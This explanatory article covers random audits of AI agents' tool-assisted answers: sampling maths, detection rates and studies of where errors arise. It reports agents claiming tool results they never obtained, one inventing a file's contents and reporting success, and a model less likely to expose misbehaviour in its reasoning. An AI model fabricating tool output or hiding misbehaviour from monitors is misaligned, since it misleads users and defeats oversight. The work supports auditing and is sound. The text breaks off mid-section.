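# Random audits of AI tool use: what they can show about correctness and what they must assume

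## What a random audit of tool-assisted output checks

Many AI systems answer questions with the help of tools, which are software outside the AI model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a database, a calculator or an interpreter that runs a program. An agent is a system that decides by itself which tools to call. A tool-assisted output is an AI system's answer or action that depends on the result of at least one tool call. AI systems can easily produce more of these outputs than people can check. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) expect software, and increasingly other AI agents, to do most of the checking at that scale.

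An audit is a check of an AI system's output by a checker, which can be a person, program or model other than the system that produced it. In a random audit, chance decides what the checker looks at. The checker may examine a random sample from a large set of outputs, or may put random challenges to a single output. These challenges are questions or tests drawn at random after the output can no longer change.

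### The invoice agent

A company's accounts department uses an AI agent to answer questions about supplier invoices. The agent answers 10,000 questions a month, each by querying a database and reporting the result. On 31 March, a clerk asks how much the company owes a supplier called Brandt Metals, and the agent replies that it owes €41,300.

That reply took five steps. The agent chooses a tool, here the invoice database, and then chooses the inputs, which are Brandt's supplier number and a filter for unpaid invoices. The tool runs, the agent reads the rows it returns, and the agent reports a figure to the clerk. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) describes the same process for business software in general, in which a user's question leads to a structured call and the model puts the response into plain language.

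Any of the five steps can go wrong on its own. The agent might query the purchase-order database, which lists what the company ordered, not what it owes. Or it might pick the right database but enter the number of Brandt Logistics, a different firm. An input error like this may not look like one, because the database returns a real balance for a real supplier. Such errors are more likely when the question is vague. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing inputs instead of asking for them.

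The running step can have faults that the agent did not cause. A call passes through several layers of software on its way to a program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these layers can alter a correct call, often without any error message. The study mainly covered the commands that coding agents send to a computer. A similar fault in the invoice example would be a layer dropping the filter, so that the database returns paid invoices along with unpaid ones.

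In the reading step, the agent may have the right rows but mistake the amounts invoiced for the amounts still owed. *FAMA* (2026), a study of open-source models that use tools, lists this kind of error, in which the model fails to extract the right information from a response that contains it. In the reporting step, the agent may read €41,300 correctly but write €43,100. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, concludes that most of the misattributed numbers it found would disappear if software inserted values from the result files instead of agents retyping them.

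An obvious way to check the Brandt answer is to replay the recorded tool call on the same inputs and compare the results.

| Step | Error in the example | What a replay of the same call does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Purchase orders instead of invoices | Repeats the error |
| Choosing the inputs | Number of Brandt Logistics | Repeats the error |
| Running the tool | A software layer drops the filter | Exposes a one-off fault; repeats a fault built into the route |
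| Reading the result | Amounts invoiced taken for amounts owed | Exposes the error only if the checker also reads the rows afresh and compares them with the answer |
| Reporting the result | €43,100 instead of €41,300 | Exposes the error only if the checker also compares the result with the answer |

Eigner and colleagues have useful terms for the top two rows. They separate the claim (what somebody states or wants to know), the artefact (what actually runs) and the verdict (what the tool returns). A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but it can't ensure that the artefact matches the claim. A wrong database or supplier number is a mismatch between claim and artefact. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark with simulated tools. All 10,396 replayed calls reproduced the logged result, although more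 than half of the agents' answers in the ordinary test runs counted as wrong. Gurram's checking program found those errors by working out which call the user's question required and comparing the agent's tool, inputs and reported values with that.

A replay can also suggest a mistake the agent didn't make. If the company pays Brandt on 2 April and the checker replays the call on 10 April, the balance will have changed. And if the call had sent a payment, replaying it would send the payment again. Yang and colleagues warn that rerunning a recorded call is neither safe nor repeatable. Their method observes what each layer received without executing anything.

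Sometimes an auditor has no tool call to replay because the agent never made one. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucination" for an agent's claim to have completed a step it never performed, and Gurram observed agents that reported tool results without running any tool. An audit therefore has to keep tool execution, the actual running of a tool on given inputs, separate from the AI's report of it. For this purpose, the software that runs the tool, rather than the AI model, can produce a signed record of the call, known as a receipt.

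In every check in the example, an answer is right if it gives the figure the invoice database supports. If somebody typed a wrong amount into the database in February, even a perfect audit of the agent will confirm it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make the same reservation about retrieved documents, since checking an answer against a source does not check the source.

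### Few wrong answers, or this answer right

An audit of the invoice agent may support a claim about a set ("few of March's 10,000 answers are wrong") or about one item ("the answer €41,300 is right"). People easily infer one from the other, and the example shows why they shouldn't.

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 queries concern credit notes in a foreign currency, and the agent gets all 50 wrong and everything else right, so that 99.5% of its answers are right. An auditor who draws 300 answers at random and checks each one correctly has about a 22% chance of seeing no errors, and otherwise will most likely see only one or two. Either way, the auditor can fairly report that errors are rare. But a clerk who asks about a foreign-currency credit note is certain to get a wrong answer. The low error rate is good evidence about an answer picked at random from the 10,000, but almost no evidence about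 the clerk's answer, because her query belongs to a group whose errors are hidden in the overall figure.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* that accuracy averaged over a range of inputs gives no guarantee for any fixed input. They propose training models to prove to a checking algorithm that each output is correct. Zhang and colleagues also seek to bound the chance of accepting each particular false claim, without averaging over tasks.

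Checking one answer also provides little evidence about the others. A checker who traces the Brandt balance back to the original invoices has strong grounds for believing that it is €41,300, but hardly any for believing the other 9,999 answers.

### What the random draw adds

Experienced auditors often have a fair idea of where to find errors, but if they choose what to check on that basis, other people can learn their habits. If an auditor always checks invoices above €50,000, the agent's developer can take care over those and neglect the rest. This can happen without any cheating, because a developer who fixes only the errors that audits find will improve the agent mainly on large invoices.

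When the sample is drawn at random after the agent has committed to its answers, the producer can't know which parts to prepare specially. Eigner and colleagues enforce a similar order by freezing the list of claims before any checking tool runs, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one.

Random selection also lets auditors calculate the chance of missing every error. If 200 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, one random draw misses them with probability 0.98, and 100 independent draws all miss them with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing whether organisations still understand the research that AI produces for them, uses the same arithmetic to set the number of audits. If a quarter of the audited contributions would fail, 17 random audits find at least one failure with 99% probability.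 This figure assumes that failures are independent and that auditors do not follow hints of risk. Following hints may well find more errors, and the proposal allows it, but calls for keeping a portion of the audits random so that results remain comparable over time. Nobody can calculate the chance of a miss for a hand-picked sample, because nobody knows how likely the auditor was to choose the answers that contain errors.

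The same reasoning applies within a single output. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that an AI system claims is free of conflicts. Before any questioning, the organiser lists all J requirements the schedule must meet, then draws one at random. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, and the organiser draws a failed requirement with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says in defence of the schedule.

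In Brandt's case, suppose the balance is the sum of 40 unpaid invoices. Each must be included in the sum at the right amount. If the agent got one invoice wrong, a single random draw has a 1 in 40 chance of picking it. The list of invoices has to come from the database, because a list compiled from the agent's own breakdown would omit any invoice the agent overlooked, and no number of draws from that list would find it.

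### The terms and what they measure

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | The share of all outputs in a defined set that are wrong | 50 wrong answers among March's 10,000: p = 0.5% |
| Ideal false-pass probability, q | The highest chance that a wrong output passes one correctly performed check | The checker tests one of Brandt's 40 invoices, drawn at random: q = 39/40 |
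| Execution reliability, c | A lower bound on the chance that the checker carries out a check as prescribed, whatever happened before | A clerk compares invoice and sum correctly at least nine times in ten, even in the hardest cases: c = 0.9 |
| Detection rate, d | The guaranteed chance that one check exposes a wrong output: d = c(1 − q) | 0.9 × 1/40 = 2.25% |
| False-acceptance target, δ | The largest tolerated probability of accepting a wrong claim | The company tolerates a 5% chance of signing off a wrong balance: δ = 0.05 |
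| False alarm | A failed check on an output that is in fact right | The replay of 10 April, after the company had paid Brandt |
| Sampling frame | The list of outputs or requirements from which the auditor draws | The log of March's answers; an answer missing from the log can never come up |

For a check to be guaranteed to count towards d, the checker must perform it properly, which has probability at least c, and the properly performed check must then fail the wrong output, which has probability at least 1 − q. Multiplying these two bounds gives d. A botched check may also expose an error by luck, but the formula leaves out that possibility. The formula comes from Zhang and colleagues, who state it as an upper limit of 1 − c(1 − q) on the probability that a wrong claim passes.

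Since q is the highest chance that the check passes a wrong output, over all the ways an output can be wrong, one type of error that always passes is enough to make q = 1 and therefore d = 0. A replay always passes an answer based on the wrong supplier number, so a check that consists only of a replay cannot support a guarantee that covers input errors, however carefully the checker performs it. It may still catch many other errors.

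"Execution" has two meanings here. Tool execution took place on 31 March, when the agent's query ran on the database. The check is executed later, when a clerk compares the answer with the invoices, and c measures only this second execution. The database may have returned the right rows to the agent while the clerk opens the wrong supplier's file and approves a wrong figure. When the checker also uses tools, the check includes another tool execution, and if that call takes the same route through the same software, a fault built into the route will recur.

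The bound c is also stricter than an ordinary success rate. A clerk who gets 95% of checks right on average, but only 70% on invoices with many part payments, has a c of at most 0.7. Zhang and colleagues use this stricter bound because a producer might give accurate answers in a form that is harder to check, and an average over easier cases would not reveal the resulting drop in checking accuracy.

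The target δ limits the chance that a wrong claim is accepted, which is different from the chance that an accepted claim is wrong. If nearly all the balances submitted for checking were wrong, most of the accepted ones could be wrong too, even with δ at 5%.

False alarms need separate attention because no formula for detection includes them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes this limitation in its own model of audits, in which an instrument can reach perfect detection by flagging everything. A clerk who rejected all 10,000 answers would miss no errors but would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding checks creates a milder form of the same problem, since each one is another chance for a right answer to be rejected.

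People can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about how useful audits are. One view is that checking a random sample of outputs bounds the error rate well enough to rely on the system. Another is that random challenges can give grounds for trusting a single answer. A third is that software should record or prove every tool call, so that less depends on sampling. Sceptics think clean audits provide little evidence about rare errors, which may be the ones that matter most. Much of the disagreement is about whether to assume that the checker carries out the check correctly and that the inputs and the audited items were properly chosen.

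## Where tool-assisted answers go wrong, and how often

An auditor needs to know how common errors are to decide how many checks to run, and at which step they arise to choose checks that will catch them. Researchers study these errors by tracing wrong answers back to their source or by damaging one step on purpose and seeing whether the final answer is still right. Gurram did both in a study that came out in April 2026 and has since been revised.

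The study covers 33,583 traces, which are logs of single runs, from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Gurram's validator, a checking program, tests whether the tools, inputs, reported values and any changes to stored data were correct. A run has to pass every test that applies to it. For the 12,673 traces that kept only the final answer, the validator could test only that answer. The replay of logged calls left out the calendar because several runs shared it at the same time and could change what the others saw.

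In ordinary runs, accuracy varied widely between models given the same tasks and software. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77.1% of its runs right, though it had only 35, while Gemini-2.0-Flash got 5.6% of 306 right. DeepSeek-V3 got 69.3% right. It called the right tools in 77.8% of runs and used the right inputs in 73.9%.

These models are old as of October 2026, and some, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, are very old. Gurram is also an independent researcher working alone, and the revised version of the study withdraws several claims made in earlier versions. The study is therefore better evidence about how errors arise than about how often current agents make them.

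### Tool results without a tool call

In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to run code that it had not run. Gurram counted how often agents similarly reported a tool result when no call had run. This happened in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates come from a sample of 50 to 200 runs per model. GPT-4o had only 50 runs, so its true rate could be as high as 7%. The rates are also lower bounds, since the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged in the same runs.

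Much of the fabrication came from the harness, the software that passes a model's calls to the tools and returns the results. The model wrote its next action as text, which the harness should then have run. But nothing made the model stop after writing the action, so it could go on to write a final answer. When it did, the harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without running the action. Of the proprietary models' 469 runs with no tool call, 462 followed this pattern.

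In the invoice example, the agent would write a correct query for Brandt's unpaid invoices and an invented balance below it. The software would pass the balance to the clerk and discard the query. An auditor who read only the agent's text would see a sensible query and a plausible balance, and would have to check for a receipt to discover that the query never ran.

The interface can change how often a model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness but in 93.5% with a built-in function-calling format. The harness isn't the only factor, though, because GPT-4.1-nano called tools in 99% of runs under the same conditions. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause either. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a separate set of tasks, agents gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

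### One wrong input

If the invoice agent enters the number of Brandt Logistics instead of Brandt Metals, it might still detect the mistake from the result. To test this, Gurram intercepted the first tool call of a run after the model had written it and replaced one input with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London or another patient's number. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. The same model also did the same task without interference.

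Over 1,085 such pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. This average understates the effect, because in many runs the agent never made a working call to alter. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is only descriptive, since it selects pairs by what happened in the altered run. Agents rarely recovered by noticing the wrong result and repeating the call correctly. Software that checks the format of inputs can't catch a swap such as Manchester for London, because both are valid cities. Comparing the inputs with the user's question would be a more direct remedy, but Gurram has not properly tested it.

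Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate barely changed, from 94.9% before to 95.4% after, because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, which left few calls to corrupt. This kind of test can make an agent look robust when it isn't using its tools.

### The same runs under different graders

An error rate also depends on the grader. On the 306 ordinary runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash, a text-matching rule marked 63.4% of answers correct, while the validator marked 5.6% correct. The benchmark's reference answers described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but didn't give the correct temperature. The rule accepted any answer that shared certain words with the reference, so an invented forecast could pass if it mentioned Mumbai.

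Language models acting as judges missed most of the effect of a wrong input. The error rate rose by 22 percentage points when measured by the validator but by only 2.5 points when measured by the majority vote of a three-model panel, and it fell under the text-matching rule. The panel had the same uninformative references, and it marked about two thirds of the answers wrong whether or not Gurram had altered the call.

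Human annotators did no better with those references. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely. Among the runs the validator could score, their majority label differed from the validator's on 18. The recomputed tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent gave a plausible answer without running a tool. The benchmark's list of correct calls was also unreliable, as it contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks. The validator deserves some caution because Gurram developed its rules while looking at parts of the same data.

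### Newer models

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models, including Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude-Sonnet-4.5, on 750 tasks that required a tool. Each simulated tool returned a value that differed from what a model would probably remember, so Soni could tell from the answer whether the model had used the result. The harness ran any valid call before requesting the final answer, which removes the main cause of fabrication in Gurram's study.

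Models skipped the required tool in 11.8% to 28.5% of tasks. They called the tool but ignored its result in 0.7% to 30.4% of tasks, although only two models, both Llama-3.1, exceeded 6%. They called the tool and then added invented details in only 0.13% to 2.42%. Grok-4.3, the best of the 19 models, used its tools properly in 86.3% of tasks.

The difference between Gurram's 42.5% and Soni's 2.42% doesn't show that fabrication has almost disappeared, because Soni counts invented details as fabrication only if the model made a real call first. Soni classifies a model that reports a result without making any call under skipped tools, along with models that answer from memory and don't claim to have used a tool. Soni also left two models out of the ranking because they wrote tool-style answers without cleanly executed calls, so the ranking may exclude the clearest cases of what Gurram measured.

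Developers publish broader measures for their newest models. OpenAI released a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the model in September. In the report's simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for the coding agent Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the count covers misbehaviour in general, so it can't be converted into a rate of invented tool results. It also depends on what the flagging process catches, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any tested Claude model on nearly every honesty measure, according to a summary of its system card in the unofficial guide *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The failures Anthropic tracked include disclaiming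 tool results.

Users still run into the problem. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial page, collects bug reports about a coding agent that described output no tool had produced. One report concerns a batch of simultaneous calls, some of which the software had cancelled. These reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, because nobody knows how many runs drew no complaint.

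### When the tool fails or returns a wrong value

Agents handle a failed tool call much better when the tool returns an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models call a tool and gave them an unusable result, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!". With a prompt typical of business use, Gemini-2.5-Flash misled the user in 14.1% of cases, either by stating a value that the result couldn't support or by inventing a reason for withholding it. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but redacted the value. For the invoice agent, the dangerous case would be an empty result marked as successful, which the agent could report as a balance of zero.

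When Sethi and colleagues changed the prompt to make the model state, on a separate line before its answer, whether the retrieval had worked, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would lead a model to reject a good result. The grader was a model from the same family as the one under test, and the team validated it on only 30 answers, all labelled by one person.

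An agent can also cover up a failure with further actions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that cannot download a file, makes up the contents, saves them and reports success. An auditor who checked only that the file existed would find nothing wrong.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar divide between visible and silent faults. Their five agent setups passed on average about 37 of 40 scenarios with faults such as timeouts and error messages, but only 19 of 40 in which the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When asked for India's current population in one scenario, three of the five reported the 2011 census figure as current, even though the tool's result included the year. Retrying the call fixed timeouts for the weakest agent but barely helped with stale data. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disrupted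 several stages of tool use in seven models and also found that altered tool output was the biggest source of failure.

A plausible wrong number gives an agent even fewer signs of an error. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and secretly replaced one tool result per run with a wrong value. In one run, the tool evaluated 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and returned 88/5 instead of 16. With no checking procedure, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

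The researchers then tried three arrangements. One required the agent to reconsider its answer before submitting it. Another let it have a fresh copy of the model verify the answer, and the third let it test the answer by a different mathematical method. They counted any attempt to confirm the result as a check, including repeating the calculation.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the agent checked | Right after a check | Right without a check |
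|---|---|---|---|
| Required reconsideration | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional test by another method | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

Checks nearly always led to the right answer, and the optional arrangements did worse mainly because agents often didn't check. They called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 runs. But the experiment made checking easy. The problems were simple enough to solve mentally, and since only one result per run was false, an agent could get the true value by repeating the call. Eleven of the 50 checks under required reconsideration were repeated calls. The agents also chose when to check, and may have checked mostly when the error was easy to spot.

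Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, examined what happens when the check is corrupted too. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, consists of questions about small data tables. The tables stay correct, but a program alters what the tools return, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. On 118 tasks in three harnesses, a GPT model's success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

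When the program altered only one result, doing the task a second time worked very well, raising Claude Haiku 4.5 from 89% to 100% correct. Instructions to verify the first answer did no better than an ordinary second attempt. When later results could also be false, agents kept the false value even after checking it in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence, so it would be unfair to say that the agents ignored the truth.

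A smaller experiment on 24 tasks from public tables isolates the effect of the evidence. With clean evidence at the second stage, agents that started afresh got 48 of 48 answers right, and agents that reviewed their earlier work got 47 of 48. With fully corrupted evidence, both groups got 0 of 48. An auditor who replays the Brandt query through a layer that always drops the filter has the same problem, because the replay also returns unfiltered results.

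### Why an error rate cannot move between deployments

The studies tested different steps, and their percentages are shares of different things.

| Study | Steps tested | What the rates are shares of |
|---|---|---|
| Gurram, ordinary runs | Choosing the tool and inputs, making the call, reading and reporting | Tasks whose correct result the validator could determine |
| Gurram, altered inputs | Effect of a wrong input on the later steps | Runs in which the first call, if there was one, received a wrong input |
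| Soni | Making the call, reading and reporting | Tasks that required a tool |
| Sethi and colleagues | Reading and reporting after the tool failed | Calls that returned nothing usable |
| Mazumder and Lia | Mainly reading and reporting after a fault | Scenarios with one deliberate fault |
| Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | Reading and reporting after a false result | Runs in which a false result reached the agent |
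| Tao and Yin | Reading and reporting after one or more false results | Tasks with altered tool output, including some runs that the alteration never reached |

The experiments with deliberate faults estimate how often an agent passes a fault on, but not how often faults occur in ordinary use, and calculating an error rate requires both. If a tool returns a plausible false result for a share f of answers, and the agent passes on a share a of those results, these errors contribute f × a to p.

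Claude Haiku 4.5 got 8 of 29 mathematics problems wrong after a false result, so a was about 28%. If the invoice agent had the same a and the database returned a false balance once in 1,000 queries, about 3 of the month's 10,000 answers would be wrong because of false balances. If a software update began dropping the filter from one query in 20, about 140 would be wrong, although the agent had not changed. The value of a might also differ from 28%, because invoices are not mathematics problems and a persistent fault would corrupt the agent's own checks.

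Changes to the harness can matter just as much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ordinary runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when Gurram showed it which inputs each tool expected. An error rate therefore describes one combination of model, harness, tools, questions and grader. The company can use these studies to decide which steps to check, but to learn its own p it has to grade a sample of its agent's answers, and repeat this whenever the model or the software changes.

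## The case for sampling outputs to bound the error rate

The main argument for sampling is that the number of checks needed depends on the error rate to be detected and the confidence wanted, and hardly at all on how many answers the system produces. If about 300 checks find no errors, they can show that fewer than 1% of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly answers are wrong, and about the same number would be enough for a million answers. At ten minutes per check, the work takes 50 hours in both cases, which averages 18 seconds per answer for 10,000 answers and less than a fifth of a second for a million.

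Sampling also doesn't require the auditor to know in advance how the agent fails. An auditor who starts from the clerk's question and works out the balance again can catch a wrong supplier number, a dropped filter or an invented result without looking specifically for any of them.

### How many audits a conclusion needs

One random draw picks a wrong answer with probability p, and the check then exposes it with probability at least d, the detection rate. A single audit therefore finds an error with probability at least pd. If the draws are independent, n audits all miss with probability at most (1 − pd)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one detection is at least

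1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

Multiplying the chances for successive checks is legitimate because d is a bound that holds whatever happened in earlier checks.

Suppose 100 of the invoice agent's 10,000 answers are wrong and every check is flawless, so that p = 0.01 and d = 1. Then the probability that 300 audits find no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and the probability that they find at least one is 95.1%.

That calculation allows the auditor to draw the same answer twice, which a real audit would avoid. Without repeats, the first draw is a correct answer with probability 9,900/10,000, the second is then correct with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on for 300 factors. Their product is 4.7%, so the chance of a detection is 95.3%. For fallible checks, let P(k) be the probability that the sample contains exactly k wrong answers. The checks miss all k with probability at most (1 − d)ᵏ, so the chance that the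 audit detects no wrong answers is at most the sum of P(k)(1 − d)ᵏ over all k.

The exact version also shows how little the total matters when the error rate stays at 1%:

| Answers in the month | Wrong answers | Chance that 300 flawless audits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 95.1% |

The first row is slightly better because the auditor has checked nearly a third of all the answers.

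The advantage disappears when the concern is a fixed number of errors instead of a rate. If only one of the 10,000 answers is wrong, auditing 300 of them at random gives a 3% chance (300/10,000) of finding it. This is acceptable for bounding the error rate, since one in 10,000 is very low, but less acceptable if that one error could be disastrous.

To plan an audit, the company can turn the formula around. If it tolerates a probability δ of accepting an agent whose error rate is p or higher, it needs

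n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − pd)

audits without a detection. For δ = 5%, p = 1% and d = 1, this gives 299.

Bank examiners plan their samples in the same way. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, and its booklet *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) tells examiners how to estimate the share of loans or transactions that break a rule. The sample size depends on the confidence level, the highest tolerable rate of exceptions, and the rate the examiners expect, which the booklet sets to zero. It does not depend on the number of loans, although the booklet limits its method to populations of about 100 or more.

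The booklet limits what examiners can conclude from samples they choose by judgement. In one example, examiners pick 24 of 100 loans, favouring the riskiest, and find that the bank should have classified five of them differently. They may report those five but must not estimate what share of all the loans the bank misclassified.

### What a clean sample shows

If 300 audits find nothing wrong, the auditor can ask how high the error rate could be before such a clean result would become surprising. Setting the chance of a clean result, (1 − pd)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound

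p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d ≈ 3/(nd).

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 0.05 with its sign reversed, 2.996, rounded up. For 99% confidence it would be 4.6.

| Detection rate, d | Upper bound on p after 300 clean audits | Upper bound on p if one of the 300 finds an error | Clean audits needed to bound p at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | about 1.6% | 299 |
| 0.5 | about 2% | about 3.1% | 598 |
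| 0.1 | about 10% | about 16% | 2,995 |

An auditor who assumes d = 1 when the true value is 0.1 will therefore report a bound ten times too low.

Like δ, the 95% describes the procedure, not any particular accepted agent. A company that accepts an agent only after 300 audits find no errors will accept at most about 5% of the agents whose error rate is 1% or more.

As clean audits accumulate, they tighten the bound on the average error rate, but not on the rate in any single month. After a year of 300 clean audits a month, the company has 3,600, which bound the average of the twelve monthly error rates at about 0.08%. One month could still have had a rate of about 1% if the other eleven had almost no errors. If the company updated the agent in December, the earlier audits provide little evidence about the new version, and the December sample alone supports only the 1% bound.

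*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies this kind of bound in a protocol for auditing AI research agents. In one case, all 80 challenger runs failed to reach a set score, which puts the success rate of such runs at no more than 1 − 0.02^(1/80), or 4.8%, with 98% confidence. The protocol also includes positive controls, which are cases where a success should register. All 45 did, giving a lower bound of 89% on the success rate of the controls. An auditor of the invoice agent could similarly test the clerk with answers known to be wrong, instead of assuming that d = 1.

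*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses a sampling bound to show that agents choose tools unreliably. In its Distractor Selection test, at most 20% of trials met the requirement, with 95% confidence. A language model judged the trials, and correcting for those it had wrongly passed lowered the bound to 18%. The lenient judging had made the agent look better than it was, so the 20% bound was conservative as evidence of unreliability. In an audit meant to show that errors are rare, the same leniency would hide errors, lowering d and making a clean result misleading.

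### When the sample contains an error

One error in 300 does not make the audit useless, but the bound has to rise. Write x for pd. The chance of finding no error or exactly one is

(1 − x)ⁿ + nx(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly sampled outputs, detects each error with probability d, and finds one error. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate p is then about 4.74/(nd), the rate at which the auditor would have a 5% chance of finding at most one error. For 300 audits that miss no errors (d = 1), the bound is 1.6%.

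Correcting the answer that failed doesn't restore the 1% bound, because the sample was evidence about the 9,700 answers that nobody checked. The auditor also can't keep sampling until the results look better. The company needs a sample of 473 to show that p is below 1% while allowing for one error. If it plans for 299 and extends the sample to 473 only after finding an error, an agent with a 1% error rate has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing is then 7.6%, although it would be below 5% if the company had fixed either sample size in advance.

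The Irish accounting regulator's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (IAASA, 2022) lets an auditor call an error an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra checks show with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest. It also counts a sampled item as an error if the item's papers are missing and no other suitable check is possible. An agent's answer about an invoice should count the same way if its log is missing, since otherwise the agent's worst failures might drop out of the sample.

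The standard also requires auditors to look for the cause of errors. If several errors share a feature, such as a product line or a period, the auditor may also check every item with that feature. Suppose the one error in the sample of 300 concerns a credit note in a foreign currency. Checking all 50 such answers from that month would take the clerk about eight hours and would show whether the whole group is wrong. Besides bounding the error rate, the random sample here leads to a group that nobody had thought to examine.

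A false alarm, in which the auditor counts a right answer as an error, makes the reported bound higher than necessary but still valid. Rechecking each answer marked as an error can remove false alarms from the count, provided it does not also remove real errors.

### Planted tasks with known answers

Checking 300 balances against the original invoices is expensive. The company could instead prepare 300 questions whose answers its accountants have established, mix them in with the clerks' questions, and compare the agent's replies with the known answers. It can reuse the questions as long as the answers stay correct and the agent doesn't learn to recognise them as test questions.

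The method dates from projects that spread large computations over strangers' computers. In some, each participant searches part of a range for one special value. Most honest participants find nothing, so a cheat can report "nothing found" without doing any work. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed planting values that the organiser already knows in each participant's part of the range. If ten are planted at random, a participant who searches only half of their part has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of finding them all.

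Volunteers can also return false results on purpose. *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) combines planted tasks, called spot-checks, with voting, in which several volunteers do the same task. If a volunteer fails a spot-check, the organiser throws out all of that volunteer's earlier results and, where possible, bans the volunteer.

This penalty limits the damage even if the saboteur chooses how often to cheat. Suppose it falsifies a share s of its results and the organiser checks each result with probability q. The saboteur survives n tasks with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ, so the expected share of its work that is both false and accepted is s(1 − qs)ⁿ. Frequent cheating leads to early discovery and rare cheating does little harm. The worst case in between is about 1/(eqn), where e is 2.718. If a share f of the volunteers are saboteurs, the error rate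 of the accepted results is at most roughly

(1/(eqn)) × f/(1 − f).

If a fifth of the volunteers are malicious and each volunteer does 50 tasks, the error rate is at most about 1.8% when a tenth of the results are checked. Without checks, it could be 20%.

In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta simulated 200 volunteers, a fifth of them malicious. Spot-checks combined with voting kept the error rate to one in a million with about three times the ordinary work, whereas voting alone would have needed more than 32 times. The saboteurs cheated independently at a fixed rate, but an AI agent with a systematic fault may fail on every question of one kind and on no others.

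The equivalent of banning a volunteer is to withdraw and redo all of the invoice agent's answers since its last update. That works for balances, but not for payments the company has already sent.

Unlike sampling real answers, using planted questions to estimate the agent's error rate on the clerks' questions also requires assuming that the two sets are equally hard. If the accountants write clear questions with full supplier names while the clerks write "what do we owe Brandt?", the agent's error rate on the planted questions will probably be lower than its error rate on the clerks' questions.

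### IMMACULATE: which model produced the response

Sampling can also bound how often an AI provider cheats its customers. A company that rents a model over the internet can't see which model answers. The provider could save money by substituting a smaller model or running the right one with less precise arithmetic. It could also bill for more tokens (word fragments) than the model produced.

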